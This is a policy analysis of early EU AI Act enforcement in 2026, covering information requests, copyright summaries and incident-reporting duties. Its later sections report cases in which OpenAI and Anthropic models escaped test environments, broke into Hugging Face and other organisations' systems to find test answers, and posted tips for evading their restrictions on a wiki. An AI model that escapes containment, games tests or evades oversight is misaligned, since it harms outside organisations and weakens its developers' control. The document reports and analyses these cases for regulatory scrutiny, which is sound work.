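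The copyright requests, by contrast, went to companies that had not published the training-data summary or had not answered the Commission's informal questions about copyright, Virkkunen said. A signatory could fall into either group. A company that had refused the code but published its summary and answered the questions might not have received a request.

According to Euractiv, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Going by the list from two weeks later, the code had only 21 full signatories and one partial signatory, so at least nine of the companies had not signed any part of it. The figures don't show how many of the others had signed. The Commission could have asked all 21 full signatories, in which case signing spared nobody a request, or it could have asked only companies that had rejected all or part of the code.

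It is also unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic received formal requests in August. On 11 September the Commission said it was in close contact with both, but, according to Cornelißen, it had not said whether either had received one. A month later, Virkkunen confirmed that both had. The report Stanciuc summarises dates the requests about the incidents to October. One plausible reading is that the office left the two companies out of the August round because they were already talking to it, and sent them formal requests only when their voluntary answers proved inadequate.

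But according to Constantin, Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore have been among the recipients from the start. If so, their close contact with the office did not exempt them from even the first round of requests.

Their later treatment is poor evidence about the code. The Commission had an obvious reason to question two companies whose agents had attacked outside organisations, and it would presumably have questioned Meta or xAI after a similar incident. Finding out whether signing matters in ordinary supervision would require comparing signatories and non-signatories with similar models and no known incidents. The Commission has not published the information needed for this comparison. Even a full list of the companies that received requests would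 not be enough, because under the guidelines, non-signatories should also get more detailed questions, and the requests are mostly confidential.

The uncertainty affects companies' incentive to sign the code. In May 2026 Christoph argued that visibly closer scrutiny of non-signatories would give more companies a reason to join, and would leave Meta with a clear choice between accepting the code and facing heavier supervision. So far, non-signatories have not visibly faced closer scrutiny. If companies can reduce the number of formal questions they receive by talking to the AI Office, Meta may be able to get much of the benefit of signing without making any of the code's commitments. Focusing formal questions on the companies it knows least about may be a sensible way for a small office to use its time, but it gives a company that has refused the code little reason to sign.

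## What did the first formal information requests ask, and who received them?

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. The requests are confidential, so most public information about them comes from the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, and the Commission's spokespeople. Mätzler adds some details about the documents. These accounts largely agree on the questions but differ on which companies had to answer them.

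### How an Article 91 request works

The Commission can ask a provider for the documentation it has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, such as records of how it trained and tested a model. It can also ask for any other information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying, so a company may have to write new explanations as well as hand over existing documents. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, each request must:

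- state its legal basis and purpose;
- specify the information required;
- set a deadline;
- mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The AI Office can choose to hold a structured dialogue with the provider before sending a request. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a request when the panel needs information for its own work. A provider's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for any errors or omissions.

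Neither the Act nor the procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specify how long a company has to answer. These rules took effect on 10 August, two weeks before the first requests. The response period starts on the next working day, and a company can ask for an extension if it gives reasons before the deadline. The Commission then considers whether the delay would harm its investigation.

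The same rules allow the Commission to use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, so a request does not mean that it has opened proceedings against the company. When journalists write that the Commission is "investigating" a provider, it may only have sent questions.

Requests also give the Commission more time to impose fines. It normally has five years to fine a company for a breach, and a request for information about that breach restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten. If a company gave a misleading answer on 1 October 2026, the Commission would have until about October 2031 to fine it. A further request about the same answer in 2030 would extend the deadline to 2035, and the latest possible deadline would be October 2036, unless court proceedings had paused the time limit.

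### Can the Commission fine a company for ignoring a first request?

The Act does not support the idea that a company can ignore the first request without penalty. Euractiv suggested this in August when it reported that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a new request, and the company then faces a fine for failing to respond.

Euractiv's description fits some other EU laws. Under competition law and the DSA, the Commission can choose between a "simple request" and a request "by decision". A company does not have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for giving a misleading answer. A request by decision is binding, and the Commission can also fine a company for not answering. The AI Act works differently, as a comparison of the maximum fines shows.

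| What the company does | DSA: simple request | DSA: request by decision | AI Act: Article 91 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not answer | No fine | 1% of turnover | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Gives a misleading answer | 1% of turnover | 1% of turnover | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

The title of the August requests probably added to the confusion. According to Mätzler, it was "Simple request for information".

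But the AI Act has only one kind of information request. Under Article 91, the provider "shall supply" the information, and under Article 101 the European Commission can fine a provider that "failed to comply with a request" under Article 91. If a first request did not count, it is hard to see what those words would apply to. The procedural rules would have been the natural place to add a second, more binding kind of request, but they don't add one, although they do provide for a formal decision when the Commission demands access to a model. Virkkunen also seems to have understood the law this way. In June she said that requests for information would "become mandatory" from August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

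The best counterargument is that a request must include a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, but not about fines for silence. Simple requests under the DSA carry the same warning. A company that ignored a document called a "simple request" could therefore claim it thought answering was voluntary. That claim might persuade the Commission or the Court of Justice to reduce a fine, but it does not change the text of Article 101. No court has ruled on the point.

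In practice the Commission may well send a second request before it fines a company. It has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, which would be much easier after two unanswered requests. It also has to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response. Euractiv may therefore be right about what the Commission will usually do, but a company that relied on getting a second request would be taking a legal risk.

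The Commission can also fine a company for giving incomplete information. If a company can't collect everything in time, asking for an extension is safer than sending a partial answer without saying what is missing. The Commission can also reopen proceedings that it closed on the basis of wrong or incomplete information.

### The safety questions

In the interview with Euractiv, Virkkunen described questions on four subjects: security, outside evaluators, outside safety advice and monitoring after release.

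The security questions were mainly about theft. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people, or AI, from stealing a model. A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the file can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's filters and monitoring, and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. An AI system with enough access could in principle copy its own weights to an outside server. The Commission also asked how companies protect the physical infrastructure that runs their models.

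The Commission asked how much access developers give outside evaluators. Evaluation results depend heavily on this access. Evaluators who can use only the public version of a chatbot may learn more about its filters than about what the underlying model can do. Testing the model without the filters, and seeing its reasoning, lets them find out what would happen if the filters failed.

The AI Office also asked how companies take account of safety recommendations from people who don't work for them. For example, if an outside evaluator recommends another test before release, a company might require a senior manager to respond, or it might just file the report.

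Finally, the Commission asked how companies monitor the use of their models after public release. Testing beforehand cannot cover everything that millions of users will try.

All four subjects relate to Article 55, which fits Mätzler's account that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about that article. Mätzler also infers from the requests that the office expected every provider to have done basic preparation by August, including checking whether its models met the criteria for general-purpose AI and for systemic risk, drafting the required documentation and appointing an EU representative.

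Virkkunen described the requests slightly differently in October. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, which Constantin quotes, Virkkunen listed security, external evaluation and monitoring of use. On 9 October, Virkkunen had told the scientific panel that the security questions covered whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of, which did not come up in the August interview. The first requests may have included this question, or Virkkunen may have been describing later requests as well.

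### The copyright questions

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies to explain in detail how they comply with EU copyright rules, Euractiv reported. Those rules generally let a company copy works it can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer, unless the rights holder has opted out.

The duty to find and respect these opt-outs is hard to meet because rights holders use different methods. A newspaper might put an instruction to crawlers in a standard file on its website, while a photographer might embed data in each image. A company can respect every opt-out its software recognises and still miss many others. In December 2025 the Commission asked for views on the different methods, according to MLex's *Input on AI and copyright compliance sought by EU Commission* (2025). The Commission planned to publish a list of agreed methods and review it every two years. Such a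 list would make the copyright questions much easier for companies to answer, and the answers easier for the Commission to judge.

Recital 108 of the Act says that the AI Office should check whether providers meet their copyright duties without assessing the training data work by work. The office therefore does not decide whether a company infringed the copyright in a particular book or song, and a company could satisfy the Commission and still lose a copyright case in a national court.

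### The public summary of training data

The Commission sent the copyright requests to developers that had not published a summary of their training content or had not answered its informal questions.

The Act requires the summary to be "sufficiently detailed" but does not define the phrase. Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model* explains that, according to the Act's recitals, the summary does not need to list every copyrighted work or go into technical detail, but it should be comprehensive overall. A provider can achieve this by naming the main datasets and describing its other sources in prose.

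The Commission turned this into a template in July 2025. It asks for an overview of the data, a list of the main collections and an explanation of the other sources, according to the Maltese data protection authority's copy of the announcement, IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*. The template has three parts:

1. general information about the provider, the model and the types and amounts of data;
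2. the sources of the data, including public datasets, licensed data, web pages, user data and synthetic data;
3. how the provider processed the data, including how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

The part on web pages is probably the most useful to rights holders. Companies must list the top 10% of the internet domains they collected from, ranked by amount of content, with a lighter requirement for small firms. A publisher can check the list for its own website, but it won't learn which articles the company used, and the list may omit a small website even if the company copied all of it.

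A provider that writes in its summary only that it used "publicly available data from the internet" may be telling the truth, but a publisher learns almost nothing from it. The template calls for names and categories, which are meant to prevent such vague answers. It also lets companies keep some details secret, because the Act protects trade secrets and a company's choice of data can be one of its main advantages over competitors.

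Euractiv reported in August that many developers had provided only brief information or none at all. The Commission has not named them. Five months earlier, an official had complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including through the summary, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). Small firms that lacked lawyers or didn't know about the rules therefore probably don't account for most of the gaps.

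The AI Accountability Lab counted 20 missing summaries in early August. If that count was roughly complete, missing summaries could explain at most 20 of the copyright requests, and fewer if some companies had several models without a summary. More than ten companies would then have received a request for another reason, presumably because they had not answered the informal questions. Answering was voluntary, but ignoring the questions seems to have led directly to formal requests.

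### Who received the safety questions?

The Commission has not published a list of recipients, and news reports differ on what the figure of "more than 30" recipients refers to. Euractiv applied it to the copyright questions. On the same day, Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quoted a spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models.

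Mätzler's account suggests how both could be right. If every recipient got a general set of questions, and providers of models with systemic risk got an additional set, then "more than 30" would be the total number of recipients, and only some would have had to answer the safety questions. It seems unlikely that all of them had to, because few companies train models with more than 10^25 operations.

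It is harder to establish whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the August recipients. Both had briefed the Commission about their agents' break-ins before making them public. Around the end of July, an official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally" (Euronext, *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In October, Euronews reported that the Commission had followed up more formally (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

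| Date in 2026 | Who gave the account | What it says about recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August | Virkkunen, to Euractiv | Some developers of the "most advanced" models, but not all providers, because the office was already in close dialogue with some |
| September | Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, via Cornelißen | Would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a request; the Commission was in close contact with both |
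| 9 October | Virkkunen, to the scientific panel, via Constantin | Providers of the most advanced models around the world |
| 14 October | Euronews, via Constantin | OpenAI and Anthropic, after the office found their voluntary documents insufficient |

Regnier described two strands of requests, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, dates the Commission's briefing on the two strands to 1 September.

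These statements do not directly contradict each other. Agence Europe reported that the requests went mainly to companies outside informal contact with the office, which allows for exceptions, and the Commission could have sent requests to several of the most advanced developers without including these two. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies, so the only open question is when it first did so.

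Both companies probably received their first formal requests after August, once the office had found their voluntary documents inadequate. The main evidence for an earlier date is Virkkunen's remark to the scientific panel, but she was speaking generally and named no companies.

The August requests came soon after the break-ins and would look like a response to them if the Commission had sent the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. If it left those companies out, the requests were closer to a routine check of companies that the office knew less about.

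### Replies and follow-up to early December

The Commission has not published a deadline for the August requests or said how many of the more than 30 companies answered. By early December it had not announced any fine or second request over copyright or the training summaries. The companies may all have answered adequately, or the AI Office may still be reading their replies. According to Virkkunen's figures in Agence Europe, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in June, little more than one for each company that received a request.

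The Commission has said much more about OpenAI and Anthropic. It confirmed in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which it published on 25 November, that it had sent both companies requests about loss of control. It asked them about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment, safety and security as a result. This required the companies to disclose any cases they had not made public.

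The scientific panel contributed questions to these requests after a special meeting on 9 October. The Commission had already demanded information from the companies by then, so there were probably at least two rounds. A report that Uuk summarised on 24 November also describes the Commission as asking for "additional" information. According to that report, the Commission also asked whether new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The panel had discussed this at the October meeting, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, so the question may have come from its members.

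Both companies had replied by 6 December, when Stanciuc reported that the Commission was assessing their answers. The Commission had not published the answers or its view of them.

The Commission may find it difficult to check the answers using information requests alone. A company can describe its security in detail, but the AI Office cannot tell from the description whether the security works. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three AI policy organisations, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results and the amount of computing power used in training. They also asked the Commission to follow up its requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The threat of a fine for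 misleading answers only gives companies a reason to be accurate if the Commission can discover that an answer was wrong.

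## How did the AI Office respond when AI agents broke into outside systems?

Between July and September 2026 the public learned of four cases in which models from OpenAI or Anthropic had allegedly interfered with other organisations' computer systems. The AI Office responded mainly by asking questions, while the Commission's public warnings became sharper. By 6 December the Commission had opened no formal proceedings over any of the cases, ordered no measures and fined nobody.

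The cases below are listed in the order they became public, which differs from the order they happened. At least one of Anthropic's incidents dates from April, the wiki and RubyGems cases both involve events in May, and the breach of Hugging Face happened in July. The first two cases became public just before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and the other two about a month after.

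### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had gone to the police, but it did not know whose agent it was. On 21 July OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. One was GPT-5.6 Sol and another was a more capable, unreleased model, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reported. OpenAI had weakened the models' safeguards for the test.

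On 31 July, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) quoted a Commission official as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public".

OpenAI also appears to have reported the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says that OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office but did not report two other incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) also states that OpenAI disclosed the breach to the office. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has published the report or its date, so it is unclear whether OpenAI submitted it with the first briefing or later.

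The first information was probably incomplete. OpenAI called its public findings preliminary. According to the TechTimes news article *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* (2026), a second company, Modal Labs, later confirmed that the same agent had exploited a system that a customer ran on Modal's infrastructure.

### Anthropic's models and three outside organisations

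Anthropic's models got into the live systems of three other organisations, also during cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start reviewing 141,006 past test runs on 23 July, and the review found six problematic runs in three incidents, TechTimes reported. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unnamed research model. Anthropic told the three organisations on 27 July. Reuters dates its public announcement to Thursday 30 July, while Fortune (2026) and TechTimes date it to Friday 31 July. The time difference between California and Europe may explain the discrepancy.

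If Anthropic first learned of the incidents during its review, it must have told the Commission between 23 July and the announcement. The AI Office would then have heard within about a week of the company finding out, but more than three months after the first incident. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission seems to have disclosed whether a formal incident report followed the briefing.

Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to a failure in how it ran the tests. A misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that helped with the tests, had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described the machines as isolated. OpenAI's models had found their own way out of the test environment. A regulator should therefore ask the two companies for different fixes. Better checks on the test set-up might have prevented Anthropic's incidents, whereas OpenAI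 needed a test environment that could contain a model trying to get out. The Commission asked both companies the same questions about loss of control, so its public statements do not show whether it considers one failure worse.

### OpenAI agents on a dormant wiki

In May, thousands of OpenAI agents left about 18,000 messages on a dormant German-language wiki for programmers, which they were allowed to read but not write on. In the messages, they shared answers to test questions and tips for evading their restrictions.

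Many headlines called the site, DSEwiki, German, but Cornelißen describes it as being from Graz, which is in Austria. Either way, the case has a clear connection to the EU.

Outside researchers discovered what the agents had done and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day and called it a case of misalignment, meaning that the models had acted in ways their developer did not intend. It also promised a framework for disclosing such cases within weeks. The company's leaders had already known about the incident for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

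On Monday 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters who asked about the wiki that the Commission was "fully aware of the incident" and was looking into it, according to an AFP story in Deccan Chronicle, *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) called this an investigation, based on the same remarks. That is fair in the everyday sense of the word, but the Commission had not announced any formal proceedings.

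### Did OpenAI report the wiki incident?

Sources disagree on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported on 7 September that Regnier had confirmed an incident report about the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv reported that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Late filing can't explain the contradiction, because Euractiv's account is the more recent one.

Both accounts seem to come from the same remarks. Euractiv supports its statement about the wiki by linking to its earlier article on the Commission's warning that incident reporting is "not just a tick-box", and The Next Web quotes the same warning. In the AFP story, Regnier says "We have indeed received an incident report" without specifying which incident it covered. If OpenAI had already reported the Hugging Face breach by then, Regnier might have meant that report, even though the journalists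 were asking about the wiki.

I̶t̶ is more natural to read the remark as being about the wiki.

Regnier had just been discussing that incident, and "indeed" sounds like an answer to someone who asked whether OpenAI had reported it. Reuters, AFP and the Belgian agency Belga all presented it that way. But they were covering the same remarks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate confirmations.

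OpenAI probably sent a report about the wiki incident, since Euractiv's reporter was in contact with the Commission that week about which incidents OpenAI had reported. However, Euractiv cites a spokesperson only for the statement that there was no RubyGems report, and gives no separate source for its claim about the wiki. The Commission would have to name the wiki incident to confirm that OpenAI reported it.

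Regnier also refused to give the date of the report, so even if the report did concern the wiki, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI sent it before or after the researchers went public. The date matters because the Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay.

### OpenAI agents on RubyGems

On 11 September, independent security researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw.

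OpenAI disputes part of this. It said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws. Unlike in the other three cases, the company has not accepted that its agents did what outsiders accuse them of.

The evidence about reporting is much clearer for this incident than for the wiki. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal incident report. This does not settle whether OpenAI was legally required to submit one.

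Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting its duty to report "serious incidents" quite narrowly, since the Hugging Face breach seems to be the worst of its known incidents. But if OpenAI reported the wiki incident, in which nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm, its interpretation is not so narrow. In that case, it may have left out RubyGems because it did not believe the researchers' account.

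| Case | When it happened | Who discovered it | When the company spoke publicly | What reached the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face, which did not know whose agent it was | 21 July | A briefing before OpenAI's announcement, and a report of unknown date |
| Three outside organisations | From April | Anthropic, in a review of old tests | 30 July | A briefing before the announcement; no formal report known |
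| German-language wiki | May | Outside researchers | 5 September | Probably a report, but sources conflict |
| RubyGems | May | Outside researchers | Between 11 and 18 September | No formal report by 18 September |

There were other incidents. According to Axios, on 20 July OpenAI described another unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In mid-September OpenAI disclosed further cases of misalignment and a new internal framework for reporting incidents faster. Borak mentions hacking incidents involving Meta's models, and The Brussels Times mentions similar problems at Alibaba. There is no public account of what the AI Office received about any of these incidents. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic to list every case in which a model had breached containment, which makes sense because it could not assume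 that it had heard about them all.

The table also shows a weakness in relying on companies to report. A company can report only what it notices, and outsiders discovered three of the four cases. Anthropic discovered its own, but only after another company's incident prompted it to look. At the July briefing, a Commission official argued that the incidents showed how important it was for developers to monitor their models. Better monitoring would also give the AI Office earlier reports, though it would not help if a company decided an incident was too minor to report.

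### Did the EU learn of the July breach from a blog post?

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, criticised the EU for learning of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

If Benifei meant the AI Office, the criticism conflicts with the Commission's account. The official quoted by Reuters said OpenAI had informed the Commission before the incident became public, and the later articles about OpenAI's disclosure to the office are consistent with this.

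But the Commission has not published anything showing when OpenAI's message arrived or how much detail it contained. Hugging Face had made the attack public on 16 July, so after that OpenAI could mainly reveal that its own models were responsible. If OpenAI told the Commission between 16 and 21 July, the office had at most five days' notice, and perhaps only a few hours.

Benifei may also have been making the broader point that a confidential briefing for the AI Office does not inform the Parliament, national authorities or the public. The officials described the briefings to reporters on 31 July, ten days after OpenAI's announcement, and Benifei may have spoken before then. People outside the Commission may well have first learned of OpenAI's involvement from the company's blog post.

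The criticism fits the RubyGems incident better. Outside researchers revealed it four months after it happened, and OpenAI had still not filed a formal report a week later. The wiki incident might be similar, depending on what OpenAI reported and when.

If Benifei made the demand for more active use of powers in July, it was also a little early, because the Commission could not compel answers until August.

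### From "in contact" to talk of recalls

The Commission's tone changed within six weeks. On 31 July its officials described talks with the two companies. By 7 September Regnier was telling reporters that there had been "many losses of control recently" and that the Commission took this extremely seriously.

Regnier said that day that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies have to be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they intend to take. The Next Web took this as a sign that the Commission was reading the substance of OpenAI's report. Regnier may also have been hinting that the report was too vague, but did not say so.

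The strongest warning came on 11 September, the day the RubyGems findings appeared. According to AFP, as quoted by Cornelißen, Regnier said it was "high time" for the providers to "get their house in order" and bring their advanced models under control. Regnier added that the Commission could evaluate models, require companies to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. Cornelißen points out that the Commission had not publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents before.

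I think a recall would have been a poor remedy for what had happened.

OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face breach chiefly to a model it had never released, so that model could not be withdrawn from the market. Restricting OpenAI's released products would have put commercial pressure on the company but would not have made its internal test environment more secure. An order to reduce the risk would address the problem more directly, if the Act allows the Commission to regulate internal testing of that kind.

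Regnier also told reporters that the AI Act was "fully enforced" and no longer just rules on paper. "Fully enforceable" would have been more accurate, because the Commission had by then sent requests for information but had not announced any evaluation, order or fine.

The talks continued alongside the warnings. In mid-September, the Commission told Euractiv that it was in contact with OpenAI and other leading developers about planned changes to their alignment and control techniques. Developers use alignment techniques to make a model inclined to behave as they intend, and control techniques, such as monitoring and secure test environments, to limit the damage if it doesn't. The previous weekend, the heads of several leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to step up their safety efforts after Anthropic's chief executive called for coordination.

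These talks could be more useful than the threats because they concern what the companies do before an incident. But the companies were already planning the changes, and the Commission has not identified any that it asked for or obtained.

The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, addressed the subject in a speech in Dublin on 14 October. She said that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and that the Commission was ready to take all necessary steps to make companies follow the Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Constantin notes that she did not name any company.

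By November, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, Virkkunen had warned that incidents like the Hugging Face breach often cross borders and were likely to happen again. She said the EU was raising the issue in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. On 16 November, the AI Office included incidents in an overview of recent AI developments that it gave to the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society.

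### The position in early December

On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies and had not confirmed the investigations that Bloomberg expected. According to Bloomberg's sources, whom Stanciuc cites, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act covers internal research.

Some of the delay is justified. The incidents happened before the Commission had enforcement powers, the companies' first documents were inadequate, and a court might overturn a decision that ignored the companies' right to respond.

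The delay is harder to justify for basic facts about reporting. The Commission could disclose which incidents it had received reports about, and when, without revealing how the attacks worked or deciding whether a company had broken the law. A spokesperson did confirm that there was no formal report about RubyGems. Five months after the Hugging Face breach, the Commission had not published the same information for the other three cases.

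## Were the incidents reportable under the AI Act?

OpenAI probably had a duty to report the Hugging Face breach, but probably not the messages its agents left on the German-language wiki. Both answers are open to dispute. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm that results, and its duties on models generally apply only to models that a company puts on the EU market. Much of the harm from the break-ins was hard to measure, and OpenAI had never released the model that played the largest part in the Hugging Face breach.

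### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. Article 3(49), which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
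- an infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

All four harms on the list are results, so an agent could break out of a secure test and spend a week inside another company's network without the incident meeting the definition, if the damage was small. The word "indirectly" broadens the definition slightly. If an agent stole a password and a hospital's systems failed because of it, that would count, but some harm on the list still has to follow.

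The definition refers to AI systems, while Article 55 is about models. This probably doesn't exclude the break-ins, because the models were working as agents with tools and other software, which made them part of AI systems.

A bigger problem is that the Act leaves many terms in the definition undefined or describes them only loosely. DLA Piper notes that industry has widely criticised the definition for this. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) covers incident reporting, but only under the separate duty on providers of high-risk AI systems.

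### The code's deadlines and the Commission's template

The Act doesn't specify how many days "without undue delay" allows. For signatories, Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets these periods, except in exceptional circumstances:

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
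| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, which can be long after the event. The company must report even if it isn't certain that its model caused the harm, as long as this is reasonably likely.

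Anthropic told the three affected organisations about the intrusions on 27 July 2026, so it knew of its models' involvement by then. If the intrusions were serious cybersecurity breaches, its initial report was due by 1 August at the latest. Anthropic had briefed the Commission by that date, but it is not publicly known whether the briefing contained everything an initial report needs.

A signatory's initial report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company can't wait for its own investigation to finish before it reports. It records what it doesn't yet know and can provide a root-cause analysis later. Until it has resolved the incident, it must update the AI Office at least every four weeks, and it must submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

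The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). Companies can use it to show that they comply with Article 55. Its fields follow Commitment 9, so it helps a company that has decided to report but doesn't settle which events are reportable. The law firm act legal suggests in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the template should also have had a field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final. The firm also says the Commission makes clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

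### Is a cybersecurity breach enough?

The code sets a five-day reporting period for cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity. The code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation, so on a strict reading the five-day period applies only to breaches that also cause one of the harms in Article 3(49).

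In *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the think tank CEPA, Fischer and Presta (2026) consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach, because the breach killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, and arguably neither caused serious harm to property nor infringed fundamental rights. They cite Bastians and Herbosch's article in the legal publication Lawfare, although that article concludes that the incident was reportable.

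On the broader reading, a serious cybersecurity breach is a serious incident in itself. The code sets a deadline for reporting breaches that is ten days shorter than the one for serious harm to property. A separate deadline would be strange if a breach counted only when it also caused such harm. According to Fischer and Presta, the Commission has clarified that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, though its guidance is not binding.

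Signatories such as OpenAI and Anthropic would be unwise to rely on the strict reading, because the code protects them only if they follow it. A company that hasn't signed the code could rely on that reading more easily.

The Hugging Face breach might qualify even on the strict reading. Repairing compromised systems costs money, and a court could treat a large enough loss as serious harm to property. If the agents had exposed personal data, the breach might also have infringed data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. But Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks by AI agents did not expose personal data.

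### Does the duty reach a model that was never released?

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, published by the think tank Centre for European Policy (cep), Küsters argues that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The model was unreleased and the test was internal. Küsters reads the reporting duty in Article 55 as applying only to models on the market, and concludes that there was no clear channel for reporting the case to the AI Office.

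The Act's definitions of a provider and a general-purpose model support this, because both depend on a model reaching the market. It is hard to call a company a model's provider if it never supplies the model to anyone in the EU.

But GPT-5.6 Sol was involved as well as OpenAI's unreleased model. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". If OpenAI had already released Sol in the EU when the test took place, the exclusion for testing before release would not cover Sol's part. The code's duty to report applies when a model's involvement leads to a breach "directly or indirectly", so Sol would not need to have played the main part.

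The European Commission counts everything a company develops from the same main training run, or pre-training run, as one model, both before and after release. Under its guidelines, the model's lifecycle begins when that run starts. If a company completes one such run, releases a chatbot based on it in March and trains a stronger internal version from the same base in June, both versions are, on the Commission's reading, the same model, which has been on the market since March. A test of the internal version in July would therefore take place after the model's release.

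The code supports the same conclusion. Its reporting commitment covers a model's entire lifecycle, and its definition of a model includes the most advanced versions, even those with few or no safeguards. OpenAI had weakened its models' safeguards for the test that led to the breach.

This argument works only if the internal model shares its pre-training run with a released one, and OpenAI has not publicly settled whether it does. The argument could also help OpenAI. If both versions descended from an old enough model, the grace period until August 2027 would apply, so the Commission's rule could bring an unreleased model under the Act but postpone the duty to report what the model did.

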